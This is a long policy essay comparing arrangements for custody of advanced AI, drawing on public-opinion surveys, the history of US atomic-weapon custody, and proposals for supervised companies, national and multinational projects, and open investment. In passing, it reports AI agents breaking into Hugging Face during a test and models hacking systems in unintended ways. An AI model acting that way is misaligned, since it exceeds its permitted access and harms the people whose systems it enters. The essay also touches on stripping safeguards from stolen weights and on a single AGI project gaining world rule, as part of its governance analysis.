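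Philosophers disagree about what such people are owed. Robert Goodin argued in 2007 that everyone whose interests a decision might affect should have a say in it, and accepted that this could give almost everyone in the world a vote on almost everything. Others would restrict the vote to people whom a state governs, which would include the islanders but not the fishermen. Goodin's principle is impractical for elections, but the narrower one lets a state endanger foreigners without consulting them.

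In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane suggested a less demanding standard than a vote. An institution whose decisions affect people in other countries should disclose enough for outsiders to judge it, and should be open to their criticism. A military with a classified model would find this standard harder to meet than a company that publishes its test results, so the military may have the weaker claim where foreigners are affected. A multinational project could also give foreign governments a share in decisions.

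### What surveys have asked

The earliest large survey on these questions is also the most favourable to the armed forces. *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2020) asked 2,000 American adults between 6 and 14 June 2018 how much confidence they had in various bodies to develop AI in the public's best interests. Of the respondents, 49% expressed "a fair amount" or "a great deal" of confidence in the US military, compared with 50% in university researchers and 44% in technology companies.

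These differences are small, and even the military's five-point lead over technology companies could be due to chance. Each person rated only five of 15 bodies, so about 670 people rated each one, with a margin of error of roughly four percentage points. The Center for the Governance of AI, which ran the survey, called its findings "more suggestive than conclusive".

On a separate question about managing AI, 26% had that much confidence in the federal government, compared with 41% for technology companies. The questions differ, but Zhang and Dafoe also cite a 2016 poll in which most Americans trusted the military to act in the public interest and 73% had little or no confidence in elected officials. This poses a problem for the democratic argument, in which soldiers get their right to control AI from politicians. Many Americans may trust the military because they don't think of it as political.

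AI researchers trusted the US military much less than the public did. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) surveyed people who had published at two leading conferences, asking how far they would trust each organisation to act in the public's best interests if it could "strongly shape the development and use of advanced AI". On a scale from 0 (no trust at all) to 3 (a great deal), researchers working in the United States gave its military an average of 0.73. The public's average in the 2018 survey was 1.56, though the question was slightly different. The researchers trusted scientific associations most.

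AI researchers' objections to weapons work could make it harder for a military to recruit them. In a survey conducted in September and October 2019, 31% of respondents said they would resign or threaten to if their employer decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons. They objected much less to other military work, and only 6% strongly opposed colleagues working on logistics software for the armed forces. Only 524 of the 3,030 researchers contacted took part, and those with strong views may have been more likely to answer.

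Later surveys mostly left the military out. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026), a paper by RAND researchers for the IASEAI conference on AI safety and ethics, offered "the U.S. Government" as a single option. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI, also left the military out. So did a very large survey paid for by Anthropic (2026), in which Anthropic's own industry scored worst. The exception is Morning Consult's *Flash Survey* (2026), conducted for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, while the Pentagon was threatening Anthropic.

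| Survey | Sample and date | Question | Military in the results? | Main answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sargent and colleagues | 2,000 US adults, March–April 2025 | Whom would you trust most to manage and operate increasingly capable AI? | No | "None of the above" came first, and partnerships were the most popular of the other answers |
| Bryson Gillette | 2,000 US adults, 29 September–5 October 2025 | Who should determine whether and how to develop advanced AI? | Not in the top four | Scientific bodies and national regulators, with AI companies fourth |
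| Anthropic | 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over, November–December 2025 | Whom do you trust to make decisions about how AI is developed and used? | No | Independent experts 43%, federal government 20%, AI companies 15% |
| Morning Consult | 1,976 US adults, 25 February 2026 | Whom do you trust most on AI decisions? | Yes | Independent review board 22%, military 14%, AI companies 14%, not sure 25% |

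In 2018, 49% of respondents expressed confidence in the military, but they could also express confidence in other bodies. In 2026, respondents apparently had to name the one body they trusted most, and 14% named the military. Because the questions differed, the lower figure doesn't mean that the military lost most of its support. The 2026 result suggests that few Americans would choose the military first, and that it had no advantage over the companies.

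Morning Consult also asked a question similar to the McBombalds one. People favored, by 53% to 29%, allowing AI companies to restrict how others use their technology over requiring them to give the military full access. But 56% had heard little or nothing about the dispute with Anthropic, so many were probably giving a first impression.

Gallup, working with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a national security think tank, asked Americans about the military but not whether it should be a custodian. Vigers and Lall report in *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts* that 48% of Americans opposed developing autonomous weapons and 39% supported it. Support rose to 53% if other countries developed them first. The same research found that majorities favoured government regulation and testing by independent experts.

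The most recent polls show deep distrust of AI companies. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026), released on 30 September, found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the companies' leaders. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 58% of 1,000 registered voters surveyed in late September opposed companies building AI that is smarter than people at nearly everything. These opponents do not necessarily support military custody. In the same survey, 61% thought humans would have little or no control over such an AI, and people who believe that may not want anyone to build it.

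Answers also change with the wording. Fathom's *AI Governance* reports that 83% supported slowing AGI development until people understand the risks better, but that respondents split nearly evenly when the question mentioned international coordination to manage the slowdown. A poll that asked about military custody without mentioning secrecy, or about company custody without mentioning profit, would probably mislead in the same way.

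### Why trust does not create a right

Even if 90% of people said in a poll that they trusted the military, that would not give it a right to control AI. Buchanan and Keohane distinguish between an institution having the right to rule and people widely believing that it does. Surveys can measure only the belief. Trusting someone means predicting how they will behave, whereas a right depends on authorisation. Most people would trust a close friend with their savings, but the friend can't withdraw the money until the account holder signs an authorisation.

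The prediction can also be wrong, or rest on little evidence. Americans who trusted their military with AI in 2018 had never seen it run a frontier model, and secrecy could keep them from learning how well it ran one. In China, more than 90% of people said they were satisfied with the central government in 2016, in the last of a long series of surveys by Harvard researchers. Some of that satisfaction was surely real, after decades of rising incomes. But people who cannot vote a government out, and may be punished for criticising it, do not authorise it by telling an interviewer that they are satisfied.

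Trust still matters in practice, because a custodian that people distrust will struggle to recruit staff and to persuade anyone that its warnings are honest. Widespread distrust is also a reason to doubt that the public would authorise a custodian if asked. But trust gives a custodian the right to control AI only if people can grant that power on stated terms and take it back. For the American military, that would require a public law, which Congress has not passed, specifying which models it may hold, what it may do with them and when its permission ends.

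## How the United States divided custody of the atomic bomb

Congress has at least once passed a public law about who may hold a dangerous technology. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 transferred the atomic bomb from the army to a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission. This is the closest precedent for testing premise 7, that no other arrangement does better than a military custodian. The commission held the bombs for a few years, then custody passed in stages to the armed forces, which held every finished weapon by 1967.

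### An army project run through contractors

The army ran the Manhattan Project from 1942, but universities and companies did most of the work. The University of California managed the Los Alamos laboratory, which designed the bombs. DuPont built and operated the plutonium reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. Other companies ran the uranium plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. The army supplied the money, the land and the guards.

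The army formally took possession of the plutonium for the first bomb only three days before the test. General Groves's deputy signed a receipt for it on 13 July 1945, according to the Department of Defense's *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978). This formerly top-secret history, released with parts blacked out, covers the custody dispute in detail, but the department was one of the two sides in that dispute.

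Officers could later fairly cite the Manhattan Project as proof that the military knew how to handle atomic weapons, although the army had mostly managed contracts. Even in wartime, the people who made the bomb belonged to different organisations from those who held it.

### The May-Johnson and McMahon bills

The War Department drafted the first bill on postwar control of atomic energy, the May-Johnson bill of October 1945 (Nuclear Museum). It would have put a part-time board in charge and let serving officers sit on the board and fill the two full-time posts beneath it, administrator and deputy administrator. People who broke its secrecy rules could have gone to prison for up to ten years (Garisto 2021, *December 1945*).

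Groves testified for the bill alongside Vannevar Bush and James Conant, the civilians who had organised the government's wartime research. They argued that only government control could prevent the misuse of atomic power, and that the new body therefore needed sweeping powers. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* notes that Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence also found the bill acceptable, though Oppenheimer had misgivings.

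Many of the project's other scientists did not. Those at Oak Ridge wanted to exchange information freely again now that the war was over, according to the Y-12 National Security Complex, which occupies part of the old site. Byron Miller recalled in the University of Chicago Law Review in 1948 that many scientists expected arbitrary decisions from officers who did not understand the research. A few opponents worried that armed forces trained to obey would not respond well enough to the public.

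Truman withdrew his support for the bill, and on 20 December Senator Brien McMahon introduced a replacement with a civilian commission. Groves opposed it because he thought its security rules were weak and its military presence too small, Atomic Archive reports. He also disliked the requirement that commissioners work full time, because he expected part-time positions to attract more eminent people.

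Truman signed a revised version of McMahon's bill on 1 August 1946. It put five full-time civilians in charge of developing, making and holding atomic weapons. Supporters thought that scientists would cooperate more willingly with civilians and that civilian control would look better abroad. They also cited the constitutional principle that civilians who answer to the president should control such a force.

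The military won some concessions. Senator Arthur Vandenberg secured an amendment that created a Military Liaison Committee, through which the armed forces and the commission would keep each other informed. A military officer had to run the commission's weapons division. Congress also created a joint committee of nine senators and nine representatives to oversee the whole programme. The most important concession let the president order the commission to hand weapons to the armed forces whenever he thought national defence required it. A president could therefore end civilian possession of the weapons without going back to Congress.

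Neither bill would have let a company own the bomb. The argument was about which part of the state should hold it, so the outcome isn't direct evidence about whether a state should take a technology from a private owner.

### Truman's refusal in 1948

The commission took over the bombs in the last weeks of 1946. In April 1947 Truman was shocked to learn that the country had only about 13, that none was assembled, and that no competent team was available to assemble them.

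The armed forces soon asked for the bombs back. In November 1947 General Lewis Brereton, who chaired the liaison committee, wrote to David Lilienthal, the commission's chairman, that the services could not be ready to use the weapons unless they had custody of them. Lilienthal was not persuaded and replied that only the president could change the arrangement.

The two sides debated custody in New Mexico in May 1948. General Kenneth Nichols, who had been Groves's assistant, argued for the military that in an emergency the weapons had to be available at once and under a single command. He added that the men who would use the weapons in battle could not rely on them unless they had handled, assembled and repaired them. In a later memorandum, he warned that a job with "two masters" could fail even if nobody was careless, because each might misunderstand what the other was doing.

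Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, answered that the bombs were too complicated for soldiers to look after. They needed constant inspection, and the inspectors also had to spot ways to improve the design. He thought the military could not learn to do this. He wanted skilled civilians to keep the bombs and both sides to agree on a fast procedure for handing them over in a crisis.

By then the liaison committee had defined custody in writing. The custodian would keep count of, protect, inspect and repair the weapons, lend them out for training and let scientists study them. The definition did not include deciding to use one. In the terms used earlier for AI, even the officers who wanted custody were therefore asking for possession and part of operation, not authority over use.

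The dispute became more urgent on 24 June, when the Soviet Union blockaded Berlin. Truman sent B-29 bombers to Europe within days, but the atomic bombs stayed in the United States. On 21 July James Forrestal, the first defence secretary, asked Truman to transfer the weapons to the military. Three days later Truman said publicly that their custody was "the proper function of the civil authorities". In a letter to Forrestal he cited public policy, the close connection between custody and weapons research, the efficiency of the existing system and the general world situation. Forrestal thought the president might reconsider after the November election.

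### How the military got the weapons

Bradbury's argument did not hold for long. By 1950 the military was inspecting and maintaining the bombs under the commission's supervision. At one permanent storage site the commission had 11 employees and the armed forces had about 500, including two assembly teams of 77 technicians each. The commission did not have enough staff to do this work alone and had no plan to get more.

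The design of the early bombs made it easy to divide possession in stages. Crews kept a bomb's nuclear material in a separate capsule, which they inserted before use, so the rest of the weapon could go to a base while the capsule stayed behind.

| Date of decision | What the president gave the military | What the commission kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1950 | Non-nuclear parts for Britain, Guam and aircraft carriers | Every capsule |
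| 1951 | A small number of capsules, sent to Guam | Nearly all capsules |
| 1953 | Capsules to match parts already at sea or in places under full US control | Most of the stockpile |
| 1954–1955 | Weapons for bases at home as well as abroad | All weapons above 600 kilotons, wherever they were |
| 1959 | All weapons stationed with the forces, about 82% of the stockpile | A reserve in storage |
| 1967 | The reserve | No finished weapons |

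Readiness was the main reason at almost every step. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, and the Korean War began in June 1950. By 1955 American commanders planned to use most of their atomic weapons in the first few days of a war, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, doubted they could move enough weapons in time. Spreading the weapons out also meant a surprise attack would destroy fewer of them. Later, ballistic missiles cut the time for a decision from hours to minutes.

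President Truman approved these transfers himself, sometimes with little regard for the commission. When its chairman, Gordon Dean, learned in April 1951 that the Joint Chiefs had asked for capsules, he called the White House, but Truman had already decided to agree. In September 1952 Truman, who had refused Forrestal four years earlier, went further and approved the principle that the military should hold all the weapons stationed abroad, and as many at home as readiness required.

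Eisenhower made the last serious attempt to keep nuclear weapons in civilian hands. In August 1955 he ruled that weapons with yields above 600 kilotons, about 40 times the power of the Hiroshima bomb, should stay in the commission's custody even at military bases. The commission sent its own custodians to the bases, and nobody could insert a capsule into one of these weapons unless a custodian agreed and was present.

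The armed forces found this unworkable. If a base had warning of an attack, its bombers might have to leave with incomplete weapons and land again to fit the capsules before they could strike. Defence Secretary Charles Wilson pointed out that a civilian's presence aboard a warship could also reveal to an enemy what the ship was carrying. So the commission began to appoint commanding officers as its custodians, which meant that a captain guarded the weapons on his own ship for the agency that was supposed to keep them out of military hands. It is hard to see what protection this gave. Eisenhower ended the arrangement in February 1959.

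By then the stockpile had grown from 13 weapons to more than 12,000. In 1966 the commission still held about 1,800, roughly 6% of the total. Its chairman, Glenn Seaborg, proposed giving them up because keeping them took 36 jobs and $293,000 a year and served no practical purpose. President Johnson agreed in February 1967.

Chet Holifield, a congressman on the joint committee, described the process in 1960 as a "gradual step-by-step surrender" to military pressure, aided by the growing number and variety of weapons. He was right that the pressure never stopped, but the presidents who gave way were also responding to real changes in the danger of a surprise attack. The commission was weak partly because it had never built up the staff to carry out its legal duties, and by 1951 one of its own members had concluded that its custody was "an empty concept".

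The president kept authority over use in principle, and Truman approved rules in 1952 that made this explicit. But the demand for speed led Eisenhower to delegate some of this power too. In 1956 he authorised the military in advance to use nuclear weapons in the air defence of the United States, and by the end of the decade he had given some senior commanders permission to retaliate if they could not reach him.

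### Locks on the weapons

The United States recovered some civilian control by using a device rather than a civilian custodian. The need for the device was clearest in Europe, where NATO members agreed in December 1957 to keep American warheads for allied forces under American guard. By 1960, each nuclear-capable allied squadron kept two aircraft loaded with complete American weapons and ready to take off within 15 minutes.

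The Pentagon's rule was that nobody should be able to get a weapon without authorisation except by force. Holifield accepted that a guard might be enough while an aircraft was parked, but not "after the wheels are up". He led a group from the joint committee around the bases in late 1960. Harold Agnew, a Los Alamos physicist who went with them, later recalled seeing fighters with German markings and American nuclear bombs, guarded by a single young American with a rifle.

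The committee reported serious doubt about whether this was legal, because American law forbade foreign governments to possess an American atomic weapon. It also complained that the Pentagon had not told Congress about the alerts. It recommended, among other things, fitting a permissive action link to every weapon in NATO Europe, which President Kennedy ordered in June 1962.

A permissive action link is a coded lock built into a weapon. It blocks part of the sequence that arms the bomb until somebody enters the right code, and later versions disable the weapon after several wrong attempts. Senior commanders keep the codes elsewhere and send them out only with an order to use the weapon. A soldier, an ally or a thief could therefore have a working bomb and be unable to set it off.

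The lock separated possession of the weapon from the ability to use it, which the commission's custodians could do only by staying beside the weapon. It also caused much less delay than relying on a civilian to hand over a capsule, because a code can be sent by radio. The Department of Defense history says that the department had won its battle for custody but would soon "lose the war for control".

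Peter Feaver, whose theory of military obedience appeared earlier, uses the term "assertive control" for close civilian involvement in how officers handle weapons. *Guarding the guardians* uses the history of custody to explain how such control changes. He argues that leaders want the weapons always to work when they give the order and never to work otherwise, and that measures that help with one aim often hurt the other. Civilian custody helped prevent use without an order but made the weapons less certain to work when ordered, and the locks were a better compromise between the two aims.

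The locks still had gaps. Missile submarines had no equivalent until the 1990s because the navy feared that a crew might be unable to receive a code in wartime. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, claimed in 2004 that the air force had set the unlocking code for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros and kept it there until 1977. The air force denied this. If Blair was right, the air force had removed a restriction it disliked without telling the civilians who had asked for it. Such a lock restrains a custodian only if somebody else controls the code and checks that the lock works.

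Production never went back to the army. Contractors still run the sites where warheads are designed and built for the commission's successor, the Energy Department. The armed forces hold the finished weapons, and the president decides on their use. So the military is not the full custodian even of the bomb. This is evidence against premise 7, because the United States divided the powers and still had a deterrent. But it is also evidence that a civilian agency could not easily keep possession of a weapon that the armed forces say they need at short notice.

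### Does the comparison work for AI?

In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, the political scientist Rebecca Gibbons (2026) argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. She notes that the comparison has become more popular than dozens of other analogies, and that the US energy secretary has called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". She thinks it helps in one respect, by drawing attention to the danger of giving one person enormous responsibility. An American president can order a nuclear attack alone, and the head of an AI company can release a model that may eventually harm millions of people.

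However, a released AI model causes harm less directly than a nuclear weapon, which kills within about half an hour of launch. The harm comes later, when some users misuse the model, for example to attack infrastructure or design a biological weapon. Gibbons quotes two other experts who argue that releasing a general capability to the public, who can then improve it, has no nuclear equivalent.

This limits what AI policy can learn from the custody dispute. The commission and the Pentagon argued over a few storage sites because whoever guarded them controlled the bombs. When millions of people use an AI model, guarding its file addresses only part of the danger. The dispute also left her point about single individuals unaddressed. It settled, after twenty years, which organisation should hold the bomb, but it never led to a requirement that a second person agree to its use. Some members of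 Congress have proposed limits on the president's power to use nuclear weapons first, and most Americans tell pollsters that they are uncomfortable with one person having that power. An AI custodian modelled on the nuclear system could guard the model well and still obey one reckless leader.

A bigger difference for possession is that AI models can be copied. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* contrasts nuclear technology, which needs scarce raw materials, with trained models, which are software. Every capsule sent to Guam left the commission with one fewer. But a civilian agency could give the military a copy of a model's weights and keep its own for study and testing, so the readiness argument that eventually overcame the commission's resistance would not force the agency to give up its copy.

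However, a copy of a model is much harder to account for. The commission could count its capsules and see whether one had come back, but an agency that asked for a model back could not be sure that nobody had kept another copy. Each copy also gives thieves another target. Anyone who has one can cheaply remove the model's safeguards by training it a little further, as the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) points out. A plain file of weights has no equivalent of the lock inside a bomb, which still works after a theft.

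Civilian use also weakens the analogy. In 1946 peaceful atomic energy was mostly a hope. A 1954 law let companies build reactors under licence, and the government could keep bombs in a separate system because reactors and bombs are different devices. A single AI model, however, can do both civilian and military work. A civilian commission that held every frontier model would be responsible for a service that much of the economy uses daily, which the Atomic Energy Commission never had to provide. Even if strict custody covered only the most dangerous models, officials would have to decide which those are before anyone has seen much of what a new model can do.

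Another difference is that the main developers, inventions and investments in AI are private, unlike those of the Manhattan Project, as Daniel Poneman (2024) stresses in *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa*. Truman could transfer the bombs and the materials from the army to the commission by executive order because they already belonged to the government. For AI, the state would have to buy the models, seize them or persuade their owners to cooperate. The precedent still suggests that AI could change custodian without replacing the people who do the work, since companies and universities ran the atomic plants and laboratories under contract both before and after the army gave them up.

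The historian Adam Tooze (2026), in *Against historic normalization*, warns that people tend to choose historical comparisons with reassuring endings, such as a managed nuclear arms race. The custody story is reassuring in this way because it ended in a friendly agreement and without a nuclear war, but Goldsboro and the other accidents show how much of that may have been luck. Digi24's *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA*, a summary of a *Foreign Affairs* essay, similarly argues that comparing AI to the bomb encourages too optimistic a view of how well nuclear control has worked.

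The domestic history is still probably more useful than the treaties that AI executives like to cite. *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (LaRoche and Panda, 2026) argues that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks, as it was with nuclear weapons. The commission's experience suggests two precautions for a civilian AI agency. The agency would need enough engineers of its own to run what it held, because if it relied on the armed forces for that work, its custody would soon be only nominal. Congress would also have to vote on any transfer of sole possession to the military, since the 1946 law left that decision to the president and the commission lost its weapons through a series of presidential orders.

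## Ways to divide custody of advanced AI

The armed forces took custody of the Atomic Energy Commission's bombs but never gained every power over them. Premise 7 is that no arrangement does better than a military custodian. Testing that premise for AI still requires comparing an army that holds all the powers with an arrangement that divides them among several bodies.

Writers on AI policy have proposed at least five ways to divide custody, ranging from companies keeping their models under close state supervision to several governments owning a joint project. The table compares these with sole military custody, which hides the technology from most outsiders and puts the strongest AI in the same organisation as the weapons.

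| Arrangement | Holds the weights | Runs the models | Authorises use | Inspects | Weakness of military custody it removes | Weakness it keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sole military custody | Armed forces | Armed forces | President and defence secretary | Inspector general, a few members of Congress | | |
| Supervised companies | Companies | Companies | Companies, though the state can compel some supply | Regulators and outside testers | No outsider can refuse | The state can punish a refusal |
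| Centralised US project | The project | Project staff | President | Civilian board, auditors | Weak safety checks | One government controls everything |
| Allied partnership | The partnership | Companies and governments together | Probably the partner governments | Probably national regulators | One country acts alone | Rivals may feel threatened |
| Open global investment | Companies with shareholders worldwide | Companies | Companies, within the host state's rules | Host state, company board | Foreigners have no stake | The host state may seize the technology |
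| Multinational project | Founding countries, in encrypted parts | A contracted company | Weighted vote of member countries | Founding countries | One country controls the weights | The US wins ordinary votes alone |

### Companies under state supervision

The least disruptive option leaves the model weights with the companies but gives the state much more say over how the weights are guarded and released. People call the stronger forms "soft nationalisation" because the government gains much of an owner's control without buying a stake.

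American weapons makers already work this way. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, points out that the US government usually owns no shares in companies such as Lockheed Martin, yet controls them more tightly than it does most private businesses. It is their main customer, posts its own employees in their factories, limits what they can share with foreigners and can make them fill its orders first.

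*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes how similar supervision of AI developers could grow in four steps. First, a company planning a training run above a set size (10²⁶ operations in the rules of the time) would have to notify the government, and might later need its approval. Second, the company would have to meet rising security standards. Third, auditors would look for secret training runs, for example by sending coded challenges to randomly chosen chips, since a chip busy with an undeclared run may answer late. Fourth, independent testers would examine the finished model, and a regulator could block its release. A company that refused this supervision would not be allowed to accumulate enough advanced chips for a frontier model.

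Belfield's main reason is that governments used to learn about new models only when companies announced them or chose to give notice. Supervision should also be cheap, because very few companies can afford such training runs.

A government that can withhold approval and chips could also use these powers for other purposes, such as threatening a company that turns down a military contract. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic, which one court found to be retaliation, suggests the danger is real. A civilian regulator would reduce this danger if it could refuse approval only on listed safety grounds and companies could appeal. Bostrom adds that regulation may be too slow for fast-moving AI, much as nobody could run a military campaign by issuing regulations. He suggests placing government representatives inside the company or having it meet regularly with a dedicated task force.

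### The American arrangement in late 2026

The United States has a loose, largely voluntary version of this arrangement. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an order inviting developers to submit models for government testing. If officials designate a submitted model as a "covered frontier model", the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026). An earlier draft allowed 90 days. The testing framework is now final, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*.

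A classified test of hacking ability determines which models qualify. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that the NSA sets the threshold after consulting the national cyber director and the civilian cybersecurity agency. So the NSA, which is part of the military, already has an important role in inspection.

However, the government can't use this process to block a release, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). The order rules out using it to create mandatory licensing or "preclearance" of new models. Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) concludes that binding rules would have to come from Congress.

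The order lets officials help choose which trusted partners get a model early, but it sets no criteria for choosing them, according to Mondaq. Juan Londoño, an analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, warned that such moves could "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration.

On 29 September, Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. Business Standard's *US AI accord* sets out its four layers: each company is supposed to control and monitor its models, have an internal team check those controls, bring in an independent outside evaluator, and make a committee of independent directors responsible for ensuring that problems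 are fixed.

The accord asks companies to stop their models from hacking systems in unintended ways, as several had done that summer. But it creates no common auditor or standard test, so a company could presumably choose a lenient evaluator. It also falls short of Bovens's definition of accountability, because it sets no legal penalty for a company that breaks its promises.

Trump then set up a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that Trump announced the force on 4 October and that it answers to him and his chief of staff. Clayton chairs it. According to Hindustan Times, one of its three vice chairs is Emil Michael, the Pentagon under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic. The other two run the Federal Trade Commission and the government's personnel office. Defense Secretary Hegseth is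 also a member.

The force has 120 days to report on AI's risks, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the dangers of overregulation, so its report should arrive in early 2027. Under its reported charter, it will also consider whether the law should make AI companies tell the government about security breaches and hacking incidents. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, complained that the force had no durable strategy authorised by Congress. Her complaint is fair, because a later president could disband the force as easily as Trump created it.

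The newest addition is a Justice Department task force, announced on 5 November. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) explains that it will coordinate investigations and lawsuits involving AI and act as the department's main contact with Clayton's group. The task force will mostly deal with misuse after it happens. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) predicts that the newly elected Democratic majorities in Congress will investigate companies too.

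Companies therefore still hold the weights, train and run the models, and decide whether to submit them for testing, when to release them and to whom. The government has no routine power to stop a dangerous release, but it has shown that it can improvise such a power. In June, Anthropic switched off two models to comply with a government order on foreign nationals.

Testing before release also comes too late to prevent some accidents. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during one of OpenAI's own tests, and a check that starts when a model is nearly ready for release would probably not have prevented the break-in.

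### A single American project

A centralised project could start its checks much earlier. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* considers a future in which the US government directly controls all AGI development. The paper takes no position on whether this would be wise, but it identifies one clear advantage. A single project could decide in advance which dangers should make it stop, without worrying that a less careful American company would overtake it, although a foreign project still might.

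The paper proposes seven safety features.

1. **Information escalation.** Technical staff would report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, after each set increase in computing, and whenever a model showed a listed ability. Urgent warnings would use a channel like CRITIC, an American system for urgent intelligence. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time needed to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.
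2. **Pause protocols.** Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run through a single designated colleague. Longer pauses would need approval from more senior people.
3. **Board oversight.** A civilian board of technical experts, with powers granted by Congress, would approve or reject each major step.
4. **Audit and risk monitoring.** One team would check whether the project followed its own rules and whether they worked. A separate team would only estimate the chance of a catastrophe, so that people keen to continue could not shade the numbers.
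5. **A geopolitics division.** This would track rivals' progress and plan for crises, including stolen weights and an attempted coup inside the project. It would be separate from the developers, who might exaggerate a rival's progress to justify going faster.
6. **A verification project.** A national laboratory would develop ways to check whether countries were obeying a future treaty, such as controls built into AI chips.
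7. **A plan for automated research.** The board would limit how far AI could speed up the project's own work. If research went 30 times faster, people might need 30 times as many hours to review it.

The board is the most important of these. It would vote before and after a model's main training, before anyone used the model inside the project, and before the model got access to more systems or data. Each time, the technical team would have to present evidence that going ahead was safe, and the board would need more than a simple majority to approve. According to the paper, nobody yet knows how to produce such evidence for models much more advanced than those of 2025, so the project would probably have to pause.

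The board would need far fewer staff than the Atomic Energy Commission did, because it would not have custody of the AI and would only need to understand the evidence well enough to say no.

These features protect much better against accidents than against deliberate misuse. The board would judge technical safety but not how the government used AI against its enemies. The paper does not cover the wider danger of concentrated power, which was Hadshar and Davidson's main reason for expecting a single Western project to be bad overall. The president could also weaken the board. One model for it is an existing nuclear safety board whose members the president appoints with the Senate's consent. If the president could also dismiss them, as Trump dismissed inspectors general in 2025, members who voted no might soon be removed.

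### Sharing control with other countries

Bringing in other governments would make it harder for one president to control the technology alone. Belfield proposes that companies and the governments of the United States and its allies form a partnership to train frontier models at highly secure sites. He thinks this would be more legitimate, safer and less threatening than a project run by big technology companies or by one country. The partnership would begin with a pilot, grow gradually and eventually absorb the remaining projects.

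Part of his reasoning is that frontier training would soon be too expensive for all but the richest companies and states. Training has become extremely expensive, but by late 2026 companies had committed hundreds of billions of dollars to computing without such a partnership, so cost alone has not led them to form one.

Time may be a bigger problem. Belfield says that such institutions could take years or decades to build, while companies replace their best models within months. Bostrom also doubts that an international project could keep its secrets if its staff came from many countries, perhaps with diplomatic protection. A partnership of American allies would leave out China, which might respond by pushing its own developers harder.

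Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) gives another reason for involving several governments. If AI began improving itself very quickly, the first project to build AGI might gain a large enough lead to effectively rule the world. The note argues that company boards were not designed to wield political power, and that a single government might turn authoritarian, whereas if several democracies shared control, the others could resist one that did. The note presents these views as weakly held and does not claim to have weighed every consideration.

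Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* sets out a draft treaty modelled on Intelsat, an intergovernmental organisation that built a satellite network. The project's nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Other countries, including China, could join later. The project would hire one or more companies to build AGI, and its members would ban other frontier training unless the project approved it.

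Each founder would hold part of the encrypted weights. The note suggests Shamir's secret sharing as one method, which the founders could use to split the key to those weights. For example, suppose the key is 7 and the designer draws the line y = 7 + 3x. One country receives the point (1, 10), another (2, 13) and a third (3, 16). A country with one point learns nothing about the key, because a line through that point could cross the y-axis anywhere. Any two countries can draw the line and find that it crosses at 7. To require k countries to cooperate, the designer would use a curve of degree k − 1.

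But somebody has to unlock the weights to run the model, and half the project's computers would be in the United States. If the American government seized a working data centre, it might get a usable copy of the weights. To prevent this, the leaders of all the founding countries would have access to switches that could shut down the data centres. The author suspects the United States would refuse this, and suggests that each founder instead own some of the chips and be able to destroy them.

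The voting rules give the United States less than full control, but much more than anyone else. With 52% of the votes, it could win any ordinary decision alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the nine founders. The other eight founders would have 15% of the votes between them, so the founders together would have 67%, just enough to meet the vote requirement. No major decision could pass without American support, because everyone else combined would have only 48%, but any four founders could also block one.

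The author says these terms may be the best the United States would accept, and worries about bureaucracy and the concentration of power. In a footnote, the author says they have become more hesitant about the idea since first writing the note, partly because ordinary commercial incentives now seem more likely to make AI safe.

### Shares for anyone who can afford them

Bostrom proposes giving foreigners a stake in AGI without creating a new international body. In his open global investment model, one or more companies build AGI, and people, funds and governments around the world buy their shares. A single foreign country might own up to 20%. The host government, probably the United States, could still block unsafe products, but would promise not to nationalise the companies or force out foreign investors.

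His main reason is that property rights and company law already work, whereas a new institution would be untested. Powerful people who owned shares would want to protect the companies, and rival countries could invest instead of racing or turning to sabotage.

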